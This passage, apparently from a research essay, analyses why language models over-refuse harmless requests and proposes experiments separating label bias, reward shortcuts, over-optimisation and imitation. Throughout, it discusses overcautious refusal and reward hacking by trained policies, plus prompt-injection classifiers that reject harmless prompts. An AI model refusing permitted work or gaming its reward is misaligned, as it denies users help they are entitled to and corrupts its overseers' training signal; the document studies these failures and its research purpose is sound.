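*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also finds more than one direction. It covers 11 types of refusal, including needless refusals and replies that a task is beyond the model's abilities, and most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all the types, alongside others specific to a style or subject. But at the strengths they mainly report for adding a direction, the models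 refused nearly everything, so the directions' effects on refusal rates could hardly differ.

A model can also recognise harm separately from deciding to refuse. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found distinct features for harm and refusal in two models. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half, compared with 5% and 19% for randomly chosen features. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A needless refusal could therefore occur because the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, or because another cue activates refusal even though the model represents the request as harmless.

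This evidence doesn't identify which kind of training caused the refusal. Imitation, a correct reward and a faulty reward could all strengthen the same internal features, and in all three cases a change in refusals of harmful requests should carry over to harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models already refuse some requests after pretraining alone, which suggests that later training partly amplifies an existing tendency.

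### When refusing is worth the cost

A developer may also want a model to refuse some requests that will probably turn out to be harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model can see. Suppose a harmful answer costs 20 times as much as a needless refusal, and correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then costs 20p on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so refusing is better when

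20p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/21

or about 4.8%. If a harmful answer costs C times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + C).

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a poisonous plant, 60 of them mean harm, and answering one of those 60 is 20 times as bad as refusing one of the others. Answering everyone then carries a penalty of 60 × 20 = 1,200, while refusing everyone carries a penalty of 940, so refusing is the better choice even though 94% of the refusals are needless. The labels, the reward model and the policy could all be accurate. If the developer's rules require the model to help anyone with an innocent purpose, 940 of the refusals are over-refusals, but the model could not have avoided them without also answering the people who mean harm, which would be worse overall.

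Better information about the users reduces the total loss. Suppose the wording of the question divides them into two groups of 500, with 5 harmful users in one and 55 in the other. If the model answers the first group and refuses the second, it gives 5 harmful answers, each with a loss of 20, and makes 445 needless refusals, each with a loss of 1. The total is 5 × 20 + 445 = 545, and the number of needless refusals falls from 940 to 445.

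A limited answer can also be better than a refusal. If a limited answer has a loss of 0.3 when the user is innocent and 2 when the user is not, it is the best option whenever p is between about 1.6% and 26%. A flat refusal when p is 6% would then be a mistake, even though it is better than a full answer.

Even if a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal, that doesn't justify every needless refusal. If a question about stopping a Python process had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to harm, refusing would be justified only if a harmful answer were about 100,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. A model that refuses such a question has probably overestimated the chance of harm, or learned from a reward that penalized harmful answers too heavily.

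A reward of −20 for a harmful answer, −1 for a needless refusal and 0 otherwise favours refusal when the risk of harm exceeds 4.8%, as the developer wants. If a harmful answer instead receives −100, the threshold falls to about 1%, and refusals of requests with a risk between 1% and 4.8% would result from a specification error. In either case, refusals would be concentrated on ambiguous requests and would become rarer if the developer reduced the penalty for harm. Refusal rates alone are therefore not enough to tell a deliberate choice from an overcautious reward without knowing how the developer weighs harmful answers against needless refusals.

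### Filters and instructions around the model

Anthropic made a choice of this kind with the classifiers around Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and accepted many false alarms. Its tests had found that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Harmless research can be hard to tell from dangerous work. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen. If a harmful answer could be a million times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing would be justified even when the chance of harm was about one in a million.

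In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers use to separate permitted biology questions from restricted ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced diversions of biology queries to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Users could expect far fewer diversions on everyday matters such as symptoms and lab results. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

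This is good evidence that a filter can block many harmless requests, regardless of the reward used to train the model behind it. But it does not show how many over-refusals there were. The 85% covers all diversions of biology queries, including warranted ones. A diversion is also not always a refusal, because the less capable model may answer the question well.

Other filters make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues tested five classifiers designed to detect prompt injection, which rejected between 7% and 66% of ordinary harmless prompts. They rejected between 12% and 88% of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Those words were not always the main cause. LakeraGuard rejected 9% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of the prompts with those words, but it still rejected 47.7% of the second group after the researchers removed the words.

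A filter and a faulty reward can both cause refusals that cluster on the same topics and words, so a user may be unable to tell which is responsible. If the developer also used the filter's outputs as a training reward, the model may keep making the filter's mistakes after the filter is removed. Some filters also depend on the model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a safeguard in Claude Opus 5 that checks the model's internal activations on every request for signs of cybersecurity risk. Further training could change those activations, and therefore what the safeguard flags, even if Anthropic didn't change the safeguard.

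A system prompt can make a model refuse more without any change to its training. Kim and Kim showed how strongly the text before a request can affect refusal by giving models that had only been pretrained a prompt with five example exchanges, two of them about safety. When the two safety responses contained a stock refusal and an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 52% of the safe XSTest prompts. When they contained only the explanation, the same model complied with 81%. However, these models were continuing a pattern of examples, and an assistant following a written instruction may react more or less strongly.

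How an assistant reacts to a cautious instruction also depends on its training. Suppose a reward strongly favoured refusing even harmless requests whenever the system prompt mentioned safety. A mild safety instruction could then cause many needless refusals. Deleting the instruction would stop them, even though the reward had helped cause them.

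## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

A small laboratory could tell most of the explanations apart by training open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. It would control the labels, the reward, the training prompts and the starting model, which outsiders cannot change in a commercial chatbot. A suitable programme has five tests. Researchers have already done parts of most of them, and the rest is a proposal.

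Before training anything, the laboratory would write rules for which requests its models should answer. It would keep a prompt in the harmless set only if two people independently agreed that the rules call for an answer. It would also run every model with the same system prompt and no outside filters, so that neither could cause a difference in refusals.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Unless it says otherwise, refusal means refusal of harmless prompts.

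| Explanation | Scores on harmless prompts | Change that lowers refusal | As optimisation strengthens | With more dangerous training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Raters and reward model prefer the refusal | Relabelling | Refusal and proxy reward rise, gold reward falls | Refusal is high even without them |
| Shortcut | Raters prefer the answer, reward model prefers the refusal | Debiasing the reward model | The same, mainly on prompts with trigger words | Refusal is high even without them |
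| Over-optimisation | Little difference on average, but a few refusals score very high | Stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping | Gold reward rises, then falls as refusal grows | Depends on where the errors lie |
| Specification error | The rules score a refusal as high as a good answer, or never score harmless prompts | New rules or prompt mix | Refusal and proxy reward rise, gold reward falls | Refusal rises |
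| Imitated refusals | Raters and reward model prefer the answer | Removing refusal examples | Refusal starts high and falls | Little change |
| Spread from dangerous prompts | Raters and reward model prefer the answer | Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous | Refusal rises although it scores worse | Refusal rises |
| Deliberate caution | Both prefer the refusal, but only on ambiguous prompts | Lower penalty for harm | Refusal and gold reward both rise | Refusal of ambiguous prompts rises |

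Several explanations in the table can be true of the same model, and no single column is enough to tell them apart. For example, label bias and deliberate caution can produce the same scores, and distinguishing them requires the laboratory's own rules and its estimate of the risk.

### Test 1: Score matched answers and refusals

The easiest test to run requires no policy training. The laboratory takes a harmless prompt with a trigger word, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and writes a second version that replaces "kill" with "stop". For each version, it writes an answer and a refusal, each with and without an apology. The apologetic answer might begin "I'm sorry the program has frozen" and then give the commands. A reward model scores all eight combinations. The scores below are invented.

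| Response | Prompt with "kill" | Prompt with "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Answer with apology | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with apology | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so the laboratory should calculate the margin between refusal and answer for each prompt before comparing prompts. The apologetic refusal scores 0.3 points higher than the plain answer when the prompt contains "kill" and 1.4 points lower when it contains "stop", so changing one word moves the margin by 1.7 points. The apology adds 0.8 points to the refusal and 0.4 to the answer when the prompt contains "kill", but makes almost no difference to either when it contains "stop". This reward model gives extra points for an apology after a frightening word, even when the response answers the question.

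The laboratory could find trigger words in the dangerous prompts of the reward model's training data, as Xue and colleagues did for policies. Their examples "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal danger in safety data but are ordinary words in database programming. The laboratory should also vary the refusal phrase. When Feng and colleagues tried six refusal wordings on safety classifiers, all six caused errors, but the most effective wording differed between classifiers. The laboratory can rewrite each response twice to keep side effects of rewriting out of the comparison. *RATE* (2024) introduced this method, and Bharadwaj and colleagues later used it.

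*Alignment Tampering* (2026) ran a similar test on a different feature, the keyword "AI". It used 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH data to generate pairs of responses with similar content, where only one response in each pair contained the keyword. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking all tended to score that response higher, one of them in 96.8% of pairs. The paper also found that even an unbiased reward model can amplify a feature if the responses that have it are better in other ways. The answers and refusals should therefore be equally well written, and a person should check the commands in the answers.

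New human labels show whether the reward model learned its preference from people. One group of raters should judge the pairs under the original annotators' instructions, and another under the laboratory's rules. If the first group prefers the refusal and the reward model also scores it higher, the likely cause is label bias. If that group prefers the answer but the reward model scores the refusal higher, a shortcut is more likely. If the two groups disagree with each other, the problem is in the instructions. But new raters may differ from the original ones, so the laboratory should also check how the original annotators labelled similar pairs.

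The raters will not always agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They found substantial disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly because of differences in taste or unclear prompts rather than careless rating. Reward models' scores did not reflect this disagreement. Even on pairs that most raters had called a tie, a leading Skywork model gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, on average.

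The laboratory should record the share of raters' votes for each response as well as the majority choice. If raters split evenly but the reward model scores the refusal much higher, its scores show a preference that the raters do not share. Telling a 60% preference from an even split with 80% power takes about 194 independent votes, or three votes on each of 65 similar prompts, and more if votes on the same prompt tend to agree.

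*Let Them Down Easy!* comes closest to the full test, because it compared reward models' scores with ratings from 480 participants. But the researchers did not swap trigger words or apologies one at a time, and participants rated single responses instead of choosing between two.

### Test 2: Change the labels, reward model, KL penalty and starting model

A reward model may favour a refusal without having much effect on the policy. To find out what causes a policy to refuse, the laboratory can train one for every combination of four choices:

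- **Labels:** the original labels, or labels corrected on harmless prompts to match the laboratory's rules.
- **Reward model:** a standard one, or one with the apology shortcut removed.
- **KL penalty:** strong (β at 0.5) or weak (β at 0.1).
- **Starting model:** fine-tuned on examples that include refusals, or on examples that do not.

This gives 16 combinations, or 32 policies if the laboratory trains each one twice. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model needed about 20–50 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 32 policies would take roughly 640–1,600 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the reward models and starting models.

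The laboratory must vary the first two choices, debiasing and relabelling, separately. If it removed the shortcut by adding pairs in which refusals lose, it would also change the labels. It could instead use the method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal activations, and find that direction using pairs of responses that differ only in an apology. It should then use the scoring test to check that the apology no longer matters and that warranted refusals still win, because such corrections can overshoot. Relabelling can't replace debiasing, since a reward model can learn a shortcut even from correct labels.

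The laboratory should compare refusal rates in log-odds, not percentages, because the effects of separate reward faults add up in log-odds. In percentages, two independent faults would seem to reinforce each other. The next table shows how to interpret the possible results.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Relabelling lowers refusal | Biased labels contributed |
| Debiasing the reward model lowers refusal | The shortcut contributed |
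| A stronger KL penalty lowers refusal | Reinforcement learning was raising refusal, through the reward or through spread from dangerous prompts |
| Removing refusal examples lowers refusal | The model kept a habit it had learned by imitation |
| Relabelling or debiasing helps more when the KL penalty is weak | Optimisation was amplifying the fault in the reward |
| Debiasing helps only with the original labels | The biased labels were sustaining the shortcut |
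| Relabelling or debiasing helps less after training on refusal examples | The policy seldom tries answering, so the better reward has little to reinforce |
| The starting model matters less when the KL penalty is weak | Reinforcement learning was overwriting the imitated habit |

A main effect, such as the average benefit of relabelling, can be misleading when an interaction is large. For example, relabelling might cut refusals sharply with a weak KL penalty and do nothing with a strong one, so the average would describe neither case. If neither relabelling nor debiasing affects refusals but the KL penalty does, refusals probably spread from dangerous prompts to harmless ones or came from a reward fault that neither correction removed.

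The nearest existing study, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), compares supervised fine-tuning with ORPO by training three pretrained models with each method on related data. ORPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each version refused.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO |
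|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

Imitation alone produced at least as many needless refusals as preference training did, although the difference for Gemma is within the margin of error. This supports the view that over-refusal does not require a faulty reward. But the study cannot measure how much each cause contributes, because the data differed as well as the method. The supervised models trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO models trained on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases, and their error margins do not cover variation between training runs. Refusal rates before training ranged from 0.4% to 17.2%, so the laboratory should measure its own model before changing anything. The full four-way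 study is a proposal.

### Test 3: Follow refusal and reward during training

In the third test, the laboratory starts with a model that refuses few harmless prompts and trains it with the original labels and the standard reward model. It varies β between runs and saves about 20 checkpoints from each run, more of them early in training, when behaviour may change quickly. At every checkpoint it measures refusal, proxy reward and gold reward, separately for harmless and dangerous prompts. It also records the KL divergence from the starting model, because two runs can move different distances in the same number of steps.

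A rise in refusals can have causes other than reward hacking. If the policy refuses more dangerous prompts, it may be improving. If it refuses more harmless ones, it may have generalised from refusing dangerous prompts, even though the reward still favoured answering the harmless ones. A policy can also refuse more because the reward model accurately learned the preferences of biased raters.

The laboratory can separate some of these cases by finding harmless prompts that the starting model answered well and a later checkpoint refuses, then using the training reward to score the new refusal and several answers to each prompt. This borrows from the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate of Yao and colleagues but leaves out failures that existed before training. If the refusals usually score higher than the answers, the reward favoured the change. If they usually score lower, the model probably generalised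 them from other prompts.

The values of β give a second check. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of an error in the proxy reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. In the simple case where all refusals earn one reward and all answers another, the log-odds of refusing therefore rise in a straight line with 1/β. For a starting refusal rate of 2% and a margin of 0.2 in favour of refusing, the optimal refusal rates are:

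| β | 1/β | Refusal rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4.3% | −3.1 |
| 0.167 | 6 | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 9.2% | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 13% | −1.9 |

The log-odds rise by 0.4 for every 2 units of 1/β, so the slope is 0.2, the same as the margin. The laboratory can compare this slope with the margin from the scoring test. The two will match only roughly, because real answers vary in quality and training stops short of the optimum, so even a large difference in size means little. But if the slope is positive and the reward model scores answers above refusals, the reward for those prompts cannot explain the refusals, which is strong evidence that they spread from other prompts.

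The gold reward must not share the proxy's bias toward refusal. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 point and a needless refusal 0, and training raises needless refusals from 2% to 30% of responses. Average true quality falls from 0.98 to 0.70. But if the gold judge gives each needless refusal 1.1 points, its average score rises from 1.002 to 1.03, and the laboratory would conclude that training had improved the model.

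Safety classifiers are a poor choice of gold reward because, as Feng and colleagues found, many treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety. LLM judges can err in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues tested one on prompts from Anthropic's harmless data where human raters had disagreed about whether an answer or a refusal was better. The judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and the rest were ties. When it compared refusals with each other, those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost to those that did not 71% of the time.

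A better gold reward for harmless prompts would check content and ignore tone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) compared its proxy reward with the accuracy of final answers, which an apology cannot improve. For each harmless prompt, the laboratory could list three facts that a good response needs. For the Python question, these might be how to find the process ID, how to pass it to the command, and what to do if the program ignores the first signal. Raters who don't know which policy wrote a response would mark which of these facts it contains. For dangerous prompts, they would mark whether the response gives usable help.

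The laboratory should report the two gold scores separately and combine them only with weights it chose before training. Otherwise it could later choose weights that make almost any policy look better or worse than its starting model.

The gold judge must also be kept out of training. In their safety experiments, Yao and colleagues used a large Qwen model only for evaluation, although it belonged to the same family as the policies and may have shared some of their blind spots. In a separate experiment with charts, they also used it as a judge during training. A policy trained that way could learn to get high scores from the judge without improving, so those scores would be weaker evidence of quality.

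Researchers have already tracked proxy and gold rewards, most thoroughly in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They still need to track needless refusals alongside both rewards, using a gold reward that does not depend on how a response sounds.

### Test 4: Change the share of dangerous prompts

To find specification errors, the laboratory should first check its reward without training anything. For a sample of each type of prompt, it should score a good answer, a stock refusal, a blank reply and a helpful refusal. If a stock refusal or a blank reply to a harmless prompt scores as high as the best response, the reward's rules are wrong. This check would have revealed the flaw in the Qwen team's safety-only reward within minutes.

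A reward can pass this check and still produce needless refusals because of the prompts used in training. When Kim and colleagues varied the share of dangerous prompts, they also changed how often each of their two rewards applied. The proposed test avoids this by using one reward for every prompt, such as a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score.

If the total number of prompts stays at 2,000, raising the dangerous share from 10% to 90% also cuts the harmless prompts from 1,800 to 200. More refusal might then come from having fewer harmless examples, rather than more dangerous ones. A second series of runs should keep 1,000 harmless prompts and add 0, 111, 429, 1,000 or 2,333 dangerous ones, for dangerous shares of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%.

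The run without dangerous prompts is the most informative. If its policy learns to refuse harmless requests, the refusals cannot have spread from dangerous requests during reinforcement learning, so refusing harmless prompts must get a higher reward than answering them. If the policy refuses harmless requests only after the laboratory adds dangerous prompts, the mix of prompts is the cause.

If a policy could perfectly tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, it would not need to change its response to a harmless prompt when the share of dangerous prompts changed, because the best response depends only on the reward for that prompt. A policy that cannot tell them apart gets more reward by refusing everything once the dangerous share is high enough. This threshold is 25% if refusing scores 3 points more than answering on a dangerous prompt and 1 point less on a harmless one. A sharp rise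 in refusals near the threshold, mostly on harmless prompts that look dangerous, would suggest that the policy is confusing the two types. The laboratory could confirm this by repeating the runs with more harmless prompts that look dangerous, which should reduce the confusion without any change to the reward.

### Test 5: Infer the reward from the trained policy

Outsiders who can sample from a model before and after reinforcement learning, but cannot see its reward, can try to infer the reward from the change in behaviour. Beigi and colleagues developed IR³ to do this. It reverses the formula for the best policy under a given reward, so responses that training made more likely get a higher inferred reward than those it made less likely.

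For each prompt, IR³ takes one response from the trained model and four from the starting model. It trains a new network to score the five so that the trained model's response comes out on top. The probability it assigns to a response with score R is

e^R / (the sum of e^R over all five responses)

The network learns from the responses without the probabilities that either model gave them. A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into contributions from many features. The researchers supply examples of reward hacking, and IR³ flags features whose contribution to the reward on those examples is at least two standard deviations higher than usual.

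Beigi and colleagues tested IR³ on models they had trained with five known rewards. The inferred and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a model made overcautious by training on Anthropic's harmless data, IR³ flagged 19 features in three groups: refusal templates, hedging and appeals to safety. Further training with a penalty on those features cut refusals of benign prompts from 23.4% to 8.2%. Correct refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

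This is good evidence that the flagged features were connected to refusal, but not that a fault in the original reward caused the refusals. IR³ assumes that every change in behaviour was rewarded. If refusal of harmless prompts rises from 2% to 50%, the log-odds rise by 3.9, and IR³ infers that refusing earned 3.9β more reward than complying. It infers this whether the original reward was higher for those refusals or the policy learned to refuse dangerous prompts and generalised to harmless ones.

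A laboratory with access to the real reward model can overcome this limit by scoring the same answers and refusals with both the real reward and the inferred one. If both favour refusal, the real reward probably caused it. If only the inferred reward does, the refusals probably spread from other prompts. This comparison is a proposed addition to IR³. It will not detect refusals learned during supervised fine-tuning if the starting model has already had that training.

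The method infers the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but this doesn't affect comparisons between refusing and answering the same prompt. Many different rewards could produce policies that look alike in a limited sample. The method worked best with about 50,000 contrasts. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is more useful for investigating a known problem than for finding an unexpected one. Even when the average correlation is high, the inferred reward can be wrong on the small group of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

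### How many prompts and training runs?

Suppose two policies refuse 10% and 15% of harmless prompts. If each answers a different set of independent prompts, the number needed per policy for 80% power at the 5% significance level is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05²

or about 680. XSTest's 250 safe prompts would detect this difference only about 40% of the time. With 250 prompts per policy, the second refusal rate would have to be nearly 19% for the comparison to have 80% power.

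As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, giving both policies the same prompts usually helps, because some prompts are more likely than others to trigger a refusal in any model. Suppose the second policy alone refuses 8% of the prompts, and the first alone refuses 3%. The difference is still 5 points, but about 340 shared prompts are enough to detect it. The laboratory won't know in advance how much the refusals overlap, so 680 is a safer target.

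The prompts must also be independent. OR-Bench, for instance, contains up to five rewrites of the same harmful request, and a model that refuses one may well refuse the others. If refusals within each group of five have a correlation of 0.3, the laboratory needs 2.2 times as many prompts, or about 1,500. Miller found that ignoring such groups in one reading test gave a standard error a third of the correct size.

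Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces noise from chance variation, but a wide range of prompts is still needed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this can change the behaviour under study.

A poor refusal detector can make these experiments much less sensitive. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a keyword search with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The search missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It also wrongly flagged about 4% of the other responses. With that detector, a true rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 15% would appear as a rise from 9.0% to 11.7%, and the laboratory would need about 2,100 prompts per policy to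 detect it instead of 680.

A classifier trained to recognise refusals does better. The one that *A Blind Spot in Alignment* adopted agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found the same for WildGuard on XSTest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for the errors that remain. If people label a sample of the responses, the corrected rate is

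(measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the detector finds, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. The margin of error should include the uncertainty in both.

The laboratory should estimate these two figures separately for each type of policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge is equally accurate on different models. That assumption is especially risky here because removing the apology shortcut may change how a policy refuses. Suppose one policy always apologises when it refuses and a debiased one never does, but both refuse 15% of prompts. If the detector finds 90% of refusals with an apology and only 50% of those without, it would report refusal rates of 13.5% and 7.5%, ignoring false alarms. Debiasing would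 appear to have reduced refusal when it had not.

Testing on more prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same model five times with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Results from reinforcement learning can vary even more. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the study's measure of behavioural dependence, and the variation between runs was greater than the difference between the two rewards the study compared.

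Suppose refusal rates vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each kind, the laboratory could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points, however many prompts it used. In the study of 32 policies, each main effect compares 16 runs with 16 others, which lowers the detectable difference to about 3 points, or about 6 points for an interaction between two choices. Interactions among three or four choices would have to be larger still to be detected, so the study is too small to provide much evidence about them.

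These figures assume that each policy has its own reward model and starting model. If the laboratory trained only four reward models, eight policies would share each one, and an accident in training one would affect all eight policies. At a minimum, the second run of each combination should use newly trained reward models and starting models.

The analysis should account for every policy answering the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models for this purpose. Here, such a model would estimate the effects of the four choices while allowing some prompts and some training runs to produce more refusals than others.

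The four choices also produce ten main effects and two-way interactions, and testing them all at the 5% level would make a false positive likely. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free tool that corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates sample sizes. The strictest correction for ten tests raises the basic requirement from 680 prompts to about 1,160. The laboratory could avoid some of this increase by naming two or three main comparisons before training begins, such as the effect of relabelling and whether it depends on the KL penalty, and treating the others as exploratory.
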